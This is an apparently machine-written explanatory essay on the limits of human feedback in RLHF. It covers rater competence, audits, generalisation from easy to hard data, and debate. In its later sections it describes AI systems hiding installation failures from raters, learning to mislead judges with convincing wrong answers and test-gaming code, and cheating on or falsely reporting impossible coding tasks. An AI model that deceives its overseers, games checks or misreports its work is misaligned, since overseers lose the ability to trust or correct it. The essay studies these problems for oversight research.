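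This framework gives each professor a single β for all subjects, so it can't represent a lawyer who is good at contracts but bad at topology. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets reliability vary with context. It uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the teacher together, and reports better reward estimates than methods that select only one of them.

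### Paying for the true answer

Sometimes a specialist can supply the right answer instead of choosing between two outputs, though this usually costs more. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a fixed budget between collecting answers and collecting comparisons.

Suppose two language models estimate how polite an email is on a scale from 1 to 25, and give 10 and 14. If a rater says the first estimate is closer, we learn that the true score is below 12, but it could be 11 or 3. A true score costs more to collect, but it also tells us which estimate was closer. Dong and colleagues prove that some true scores are necessary if they contain information that preferences don't. As the share of true scores in the data falls to zero, the variance of the final estimate grows without limit.

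The best mixture includes some preferences if they are cheap enough. For example, if a true score costs ten times as much as a preference but adds only six times as much information, the developer should buy some preferences as well. In simulations, the method's mixtures gave more precise estimates than spending the whole budget on true scores.

The analysis assumes that raters never make mistakes, so their preferences always follow from the truth. In the team's test on real online requests, a program generated the preferences by checking which model's estimate was closer to the average human score. If raters made mistakes, preferences would be less useful than the formula implies, and true answers would be correspondingly more useful. The method also doesn't train a reward model. It estimates a statistical quantity, such as the relationship between politeness and words like "maybe".

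### Leaving comparisons unlabelled

If no labeller is worth the price, the developer can drop the comparison. A filter that depends only on the two outputs, such as one that removes all pairs of programs over 200 lines, doesn't bias the remaining answers the way raters' refusals can. Raters give the same answers about short programs whether or not they are also asked about long ones.

However, the reward model will still score long programs, and it may use a shortcut that happened to work on short ones, such as counting comments. The AI system may then learn to write long, broken programs full of comments. This can happen even if every label is correct, because none of them corrects the shortcut.

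Whether to drop ordinary raters' answers to these comparisons depends on whether a reward model trained without them would be more accurate than the raters. If raters pick the better long program 40% of the time, and a reward model trained on short programs picks it 65% of the time, dropping the raters' answers helps. If raters are right 75% of the time, dropping their answers probably hurts. A specialist's answers to 200 of the withheld comparisons would measure the reward model's accuracy on them to within about seven percentage points.

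The developer could also leave long programming tasks out of the AI system's training, so the reward model never scores them. That prevents training from rewarding bad long programs, but users may still ask for long programs after release.

### Does training on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

Some evidence suggests that language models can learn to solve hard problems from easy examples. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that a model given easy examples, such as third-grade problems, did almost as well on college problems as one given college examples. Easy examples are also more likely to be labeled correctly. The paper cites evidence that even people who have or are pursuing PhDs can get up to 40% of some difficult science questions wrong.

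That experiment tested models that answer questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, which is closer to the problem here. They trained the models on competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. When a language model produced many solutions to a problem, weighting each solution's vote by its reward model score gave more correct answers than a simple majority vote. The advantage was larger on the harder problems.

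The reward models also transferred to harder programming tasks. Using a model trained on introductory tasks to pick the best of 16 programs for each task, rather than taking a single program, raised average accuracy from 14.5% to 25.8% on interview-level tasks and from 4.4% to 10.0% on competition tasks.

Sun and colleagues got weaker results when they used the reward model to train a system. In one set of experiments, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. About half of the 500 test problems were hard, so the gain on those was roughly seven more correct answers. In another set, one training method that included hard problems reduced accuracy on them from 14.9% to 10.7%, although a different method raised it slightly.

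Mathematics may be unusually well suited to training a reward model on easy comparisons and using it to judge hard ones. A long proof consists of short steps, and checking one step of a hard proof can be much like checking a step of an easy one. It is less obvious that a reward model trained on short emails could judge a plan for running a hospital.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training on one difficulty level carried over much less to others. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, using the same skill-minus-difficulty formula that can predict a rater's competence. They then divided each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained a model on one level and tested it on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant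 ones, and sometimes the model did worse than before training.

Kordi and colleagues' difficulty scores had little relationship to most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. This may explain some of the conflict between studies, since many used human judgements of difficulty. If the same holds for reward models, which they didn't test, a comparison that is too hard for raters may be fairly ordinary for the reward model, and extrapolating to it could work well.

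*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (August 2026) reported a result more favourable to easy data. In its experiments, a student model learned from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own attempts. Average scores differed by less than two points between training on grade-school problems and training on very advanced ones, although the paper recommends covering a range of difficulties. Because the teacher was another model, the result is weak evidence about what happens when human labels are missing for the hard cases.

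### When "difficult" means difficult for the model

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks like a strong argument for dropping hard cases. The paper reports that language models trained on preference data by direct preference optimisation did better without the most difficult examples.

To measure difficulty, they trained reference models on half the data and checked how well the models predicted the recorded choices in the other half. If a model gives the recorded choice probability p, its loss is −log p (natural logarithm), which is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The most "difficult" examples are therefore those where the recorded choice contradicts a confident prediction.

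Gao and colleagues kept roughly the easiest half of each dataset. This improved results for all four language models they tried, and win rates on a standard chatbot benchmark were 9 to 16% higher than with ordinary training. The benefit came mainly from removing the difficult examples, since presenting the easy ones in order of difficulty made little difference.

They also tested whether the difficult examples were mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40%, performance didn't recover. This is good evidence that most of those labels weren't backwards, but it doesn't rule out guessing. If raters guessed between two options, about half the labels would be wrong, and reversing them all would still leave about half wrong.

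Comparing model sizes gives better evidence that the difficult examples were worth learning from. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. A larger model shouldn't make random labels useful, so some of the difficult examples were probably sound but too hard for the smaller model.

None of this shows that developers should drop comparisons that raters find difficult. The labels in UltraFeedback, the larger of the two datasets, came from GPT-4, so they depended little on human competence. The benchmark measured average quality, so it might not show whether a model had become worse at the kind of task the filter removed.

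A filter that removes examples with high loss under the reference models can keep wrong answers and remove correct ones. Suppose ordinary raters have judged hundreds of pairs of programs by neatness, and the reference models have learned to do the same. When the raters choose a neat program that crashes over an untidy one that works, the models predict that choice with 90% confidence, so the example counts as easy and stays in the data. If a specialist then picks the working program, the loss is 2.30, and the filter removes the correct answer that the developer paid extra to get.

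## What the collected answers cannot show

If 90 out of 100 raters prefer program A to program B, A may be better, with each rater having a 90% chance of getting the comparison right. But B could also be better, with each rater having only a 10% chance because A's tidy comments hide a serious bug. Both explanations predict that about 90 raters will choose A, so the answers don't favour either one.

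More answers of the same kind can show very precisely that competence on this comparison is either 0.9 or 0.1, but they can't show which. If raters answer independently, a particular sequence of 90 As and 10 Bs has probability 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ under either explanation, and a particular sequence of 9,000 As and 1,000 Bs has probability 0.9⁹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁰ under either. A developer who began by thinking the first explanation four times as likely as the second should therefore still think so after a million answers.

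The collected answers alone cannot show whether a reward model's scores are reversed. One version of the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the difference between two outputs' scores by the rater's reliability, β. If output A scores 2.2 higher than output B and β is 1, the rater has a 90% chance of picking A. If both scores change sign and β is −1, the chance is still 90%, because the two minus signs cancel. Any dataset therefore fits equally well if every score is reversed and every rater is assumed to favour the worse output.

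Raters are more likely to consistently prefer the worse answer in one category, such as long programs with confident comments, than in every category. They may still judge recipes and short emails well.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Developers usually assume that raters do better than chance. This is sensible for recipes, but high overall accuracy doesn't show that it is true for every category. If raters are right 95% of the time on 99% of comparisons and 10% of the time on the rest, they are still right about 94% of the time overall.

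A developer could also assume that raters make independent errors. The calculation with three raters relied on this assumption, and on the assumption that raters beat chance, to estimate each rater's accuracy from their agreement. Errors are not independent when raters share a habit or a misconception. If ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving work, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all rely on the same mistaken belief. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten research papers seem to show that an AI system is safe but all depend on one unproven account of how such systems behave.

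One could also assume that preferences change smoothly, so that similar comparisons have similar answers. If raters judge 50-line programs well, they probably judge 60-line programs well too, and a label that contradicts many similar ones is worth checking. However, quality can change abruptly, since one altered line can make a program delete the user's files. Raters can also make the same mistake across similar comparisons. A rater who always prefers neat code will do so at every length, so the answers won't change abruptly at the length where neatness stops being a good guide to quality.

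Verified answers are more useful because they add information that didn't come from the raters. If a specialist runs both programs and A crashes, that settles the comparison. The result is evidence about other comparisons only if raters do about as well on those as on the ones the specialist checked.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

The argument about the 90 raters is a special case of a more general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI system that tries to work out what a person wants by watching what the person does. They describe the person with two parts:

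- **The reward function, R,** represents what the person wants.
- **The planner, p,** is the process that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is part of some possible explanation of a person's behaviour. They prove it in one line, by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Someone who eats chocolate every day may love it, or may hate it and be very bad at avoiding it. The proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

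Regret is the difference between the best result an AI system could have achieved for a person and the result it did achieve. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. The system can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

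Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation, and find that the simplest explanations include some absurd ones. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. In a third, the person wants the opposite of what they do and gets every action wrong.

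Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes only a few more symbols to describe. The same reversal made 90% accuracy and 10% accuracy fit the raters' answers equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because describing a real person's biases takes a great deal of detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one. The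 reversal argument depends on the language too, but only requires that adding two minus signs be easy.

People still manage to work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A developer makes such an assumption when they treat a rater's choice as a report of which output is better. The assumption is usually a good one, because the rater was asked directly and has little reason to choose the output they think is worse. But it comes from general knowledge about people, which is little help in telling whether a particular person can judge a particular proof.

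### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong because they didn't see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a rater sees only some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the behaviour that seems better on average under that belief. This is generous to raters, since it rules out errors of reasoning beyond some random noise.

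In the main example, a system can install CUDA, a software package, and the rater sees only a log. If an ordinary installation fails, the log shows an error message. The system can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. A rater who sees no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the system hid a failure or never tried.

In an example with invented numbers, a successful installation is worth 10 to the rater, no attempt 0, an openly reported failure −5, and a hidden failure −8. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the system hid a failure.

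1. Installing openly is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 on average, and it looks that way to the rater.
2. Suppressing errors is really worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1.
3. But a hidden failure looks like a 10% chance of −8 and a 90% chance of 0, which averages −0.8. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 4.6.

The reward model learns that suppressing errors is better, although suppressing them is actually worse. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe that more than 62.5% of silent logs meant a hidden failure.

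Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system looks better than the truly best policy would because the rater overestimates it more. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the system gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

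At least one of these problems must occur if the rater's view is a fixed function of what happened, training favours a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy isn't among those that training favours. The proof holds even with unlimited comparisons.

Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes correct for this by working out what raters believe when they see a given log. But even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect account of raters' beliefs, the answers may not determine how much each outcome is worth.

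In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks there is a 90% chance the system worked openly. Both kinds of success are worth 10, but the rater's choices depend only on the average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. A reward model that scored open success at 8 and success with suppressed errors at 28 would predict the same choices, because 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 28 is also 10, but it would train the system to suppress errors.

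In general, two sets of values produce the same choices if, for everything the rater could see, the difference between them averages to the same constant under the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom in the values the ambiguity. When there is none, as in another of their installation examples, slightly misjudging the rater's beliefs causes only slight errors in the inferred values.

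The researchers tested the correction on four small problems with a simulated rater. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of them. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, although the theory predicted ambiguity in one of those three and the researchers attribute that success to luck. Each problem had a handful of possible actions, and the researchers supplied the rater's beliefs. Nobody would know those beliefs exactly for a real system with thousands of lines of logs.

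Lang and colleagues mention a more practical option, which is to show raters everything in a small, expensive set of cases and use partial views for the rest. This can reveal suppressed errors if the raters understand the full record.

### Competence is measured where somebody can check

Developers can measure raters' competence only on comparisons that they sent to a rater and that somebody could verify. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and sends 6,000 to raters, and a specialist can check 1,500 of those. Raters got 1,425 of the 1,500 right, which is 95%. Their competence over all 10,000 could be anywhere from 14%, if they would have got all the others wrong, to 99%, if they would have got them all right.

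The true figure is probably closer to the top of that range. But the checked comparisons are unlikely to be typical, because what makes an answer easy to verify often makes it easy to judge in the first place. Anyone can run a short program, but finding out which of two hospital plans was better may take years.

Selection can also keep the developer from correcting a mistaken estimate of raters' competence. If raters do badly on their first few contract comparisons, perhaps by chance, an algorithm may stop sending them contracts. They could then become excellent at judging contracts without the developer finding out. Sending a few comparisons at random, regardless of predicted competence, avoids this problem.

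*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most of their methods sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters, one of the simplest checks. Agreement wouldn't have proved the raters right, but low agreement could have exposed guessing.

### What a random audit buys

An audit checks a random sample of raters' answers against answers that somebody has verified. Let e be the error rate across all the comparisons from which the sample comes. The chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives

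e ≈ 3 / n

If a developer audits n randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. This upper bound is 3% for 100 answers, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000. If they find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

This is a lot to learn from a few hundred checks, and it requires no theory about why raters make mistakes. Unlike estimates based on agreement, it includes errors that all the raters share. It also applies however many comparisons there are in total.

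However, the bound covers the whole collection, and raters may still do badly on a small part of it. If 2% of comparisons are about proofs, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Finding no errors in those six shows only that the error rate on proofs is below about 39%. A developer who cares about proofs should sample them separately, and would need to check about 300 without finding an error to get the bound down to 1%.

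The auditor must also be able to recognise a mistake. If the auditor notices each error with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). For 300 clean checks, it is 1% with a perfect auditor, 2% with one who notices half the errors, and 10% with one who notices a tenth. If the same neat formatting misleads both the raters and the auditor, d is zero for those errors, and an audit of any size would miss them.

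Sometimes nobody can tell whether an answer is right. Suppose an auditor checks 300 answers, confirms that 270 are right and can't resolve the other 30. The error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the share of unresolvable cases, but wouldn't show how many of them are wrong. Dropping those cases from the calculation would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.1%, but only for answers that the auditor could check.

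Errors that nobody can spot now may come to light later. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to abandon it. They argue that safety research on advanced AI can't rely on this kind of correction, because developers might release a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment and discover the mistake too late.

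One proposal is to test supervision methods on verifiable tasks that resemble the unverifiable ones. Non-experts could judge work that experts can check, or reviewers could assess research problems solved too recently for the AI system to know the answers. Such tests can show that a method fails. If the method passes, the developer still has to assume that it will also work where nobody knows the answer.

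### How selection concentrates errors

Even a trustworthy audit of ordinary comparisons may be a poor guide to the error rate on comparisons that an algorithm selects. Suppose raters would get 100 out of 10,000 ordinary comparisons wrong, an error rate of 1%. If an algorithm picks 200 of the 10,000 and happens to include all 100 of the ones they would get wrong, half the answers will be wrong, although the raters are no worse than before.

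Each selected comparison used to be one in 10,000 and is now one in 200, so it has become 50 times as frequent. In general, if raters are wrong on a fraction ε of ordinary cases, and selection makes no case more than k times as frequent, then

error rate on selected cases ≤ k × ε

The proof is to add up the cases that raters get wrong. These make up a fraction ε of the ordinary cases, and selection makes each at most k times as frequent, so they make up at most kε of the selected cases. With ε = 1% and k = 50, the limit is 50%.

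This is a worst case. If selection is unrelated to where raters make mistakes, the error rate stays near 1%, and an algorithm that avoids hard comparisons could reduce it. But uncertainty sampling and selection by disagreement between reward models both tend to pick comparisons that people find hard.

The formula also implies that auditing the selected comparisons takes fewer checks than auditing ordinary ones. To guarantee an error rate below 5% on the selected comparisons when k is 50, a developer who audits ordinary comparisons must show that ε is below 0.1%, which takes 3,000 checks without an error. Auditing the selected comparisons directly takes only 60 error-free checks, since 3/60 is 5%. The developer has to repeat this audit when the selection method changes, but ten audits would still take only 600 checks.

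### Tolerating errors in unknown places

If some human errors are impossible to find, another approach is to design a method that works despite them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes this for debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person only has to answer small parts of it. Debate is one form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't check unaided.

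In theory, a debate is a shortcut for a much larger calculation in which people would answer every relevant sub-question. Irving notes elsewhere that systematic human bias can make the full calculation give the wrong answer, and a perfect shortcut would then give the same wrong answer. His proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but makes no assumption about which ones.

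One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob also chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose ε is 1% and Alice's whole argument depends on one human answer about topology. If topology questions make up 0.2% of all questions, Bob can mark them all, rewrite that answer and win. Alice needs an argument that holds up whichever 1% of answers Bob chooses to rewrite. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

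Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff decides whether to mark each question and returns to his saved state after every decision, so earlier questions can't influence later ones. The developer checks how often Cliff marks questions on a random sample. Irving acknowledges that Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and he isn't sure how the result changes when the debaters have limited ability.

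The choice of which questions to sample is crucial. They could come from the natural distribution, meaning the questions people ordinarily get, or from the induced distribution, meaning the questions trained debaters actually put to people. Irving warns that the two can be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within the small fraction that people get wrong. This concentration can turn an error rate of 1% into 50%. The induced distribution has the advantage that developers can observe it by running the debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. For either distribution, developers still have to assume that people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of questions.

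In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai objected that experiments can't verify ε when there are no correct answers to compare people's answers with. He also doubted that useful arguments would still work given Bob's power. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of all possible questions are relevant, so Bob could mark every relevant question. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her case without the oracle, even though the oracle never makes a mistake.

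Irving replied that there are roughly two ways to set ε. For some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can answer more accurately, and comparing its answers with the usual ones gives some information about ε, as long as the developer knows which distribution to sample. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, then lower it a little, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

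The first option is an audit, so it works only where extra effort leads to better answers. The second measures how much error a system can tolerate and still be useful, which may be more or less than people actually make. If debate stays useful only up to an error rate of ε = 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply. The reply also doesn't address the oracle example. That example may be too pessimistic about everyday subjects, where many different questions bear on the same claim, but it seems to fit specialised questions, where few human answers are relevant.

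### When the system learns what raters miss

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, pointed out that a single error rate mixes the random errors of a tired rater with the systematic errors of a manipulated one. Training on human approval could produce systematic errors without anybody intending it.

Even modest optimisation can change how often raters see misleading answers. If a system writes 16 answers and shows only the one with the highest reward, any answer becomes at most 16 times as frequent. Misleading answers that make up 1% of ordinary output can therefore make up at most 16% of what raters see. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn an extremely rare answer into the usual one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, warns that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee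 good results.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes models' wrong answers more convincing. The models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs. Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

The team recruited 35 people to judge the story answers and gave them three minutes for each. It also recruited ten students with programming experience to judge the programs and gave them ten minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

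| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Stories, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

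The trained story model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable made-up evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the judges tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

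In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the code probably caused much of this effect. In the story task, the program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a language model that compared the versions. The reward models never received the stories. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

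When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. They then kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy fell back to near chance, but it no longer declined as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original pattern.

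They repeated only one of the three experiments, on general chatbot preferences, and none of the human judgements. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the program cut off about a third of the prompts, but they didn't retrain that model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

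Wen and colleagues' figures are poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, but they may be more relevant to comparisons that raters can't judge. A reward model that isn't given the story is much like one trained by people who can't read code, because both can reward the right answer only for how it sounds. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests that a system will often learn to be correct when it is able to and correct answers earn a higher reward. It doesn't show what happens when raters consistently prefer a convincing mistake.

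Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to become harder to find as AI systems take on more difficult work. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of attempts. Newer models have replaced both. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they are more concerned about errors that don't resemble human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for, and about reviewers who have to hurry because AI systems produce so much work.

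Measurements of raters' competence therefore go out of date. Suppose raters catch 95% of the bugs in a system's programs in January, and training then removes nearly all the bugs they catch. By June the programs contain fewer bugs, but most of the remaining ones are the kind raters miss. The raters would still score 95% on gold questions written in January. Auditing the June programs would give a more accurate figure, provided the auditors can find bugs that the raters can't. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may miss the problem even if they check a few examples themselves, because the same outputs could mislead them too.
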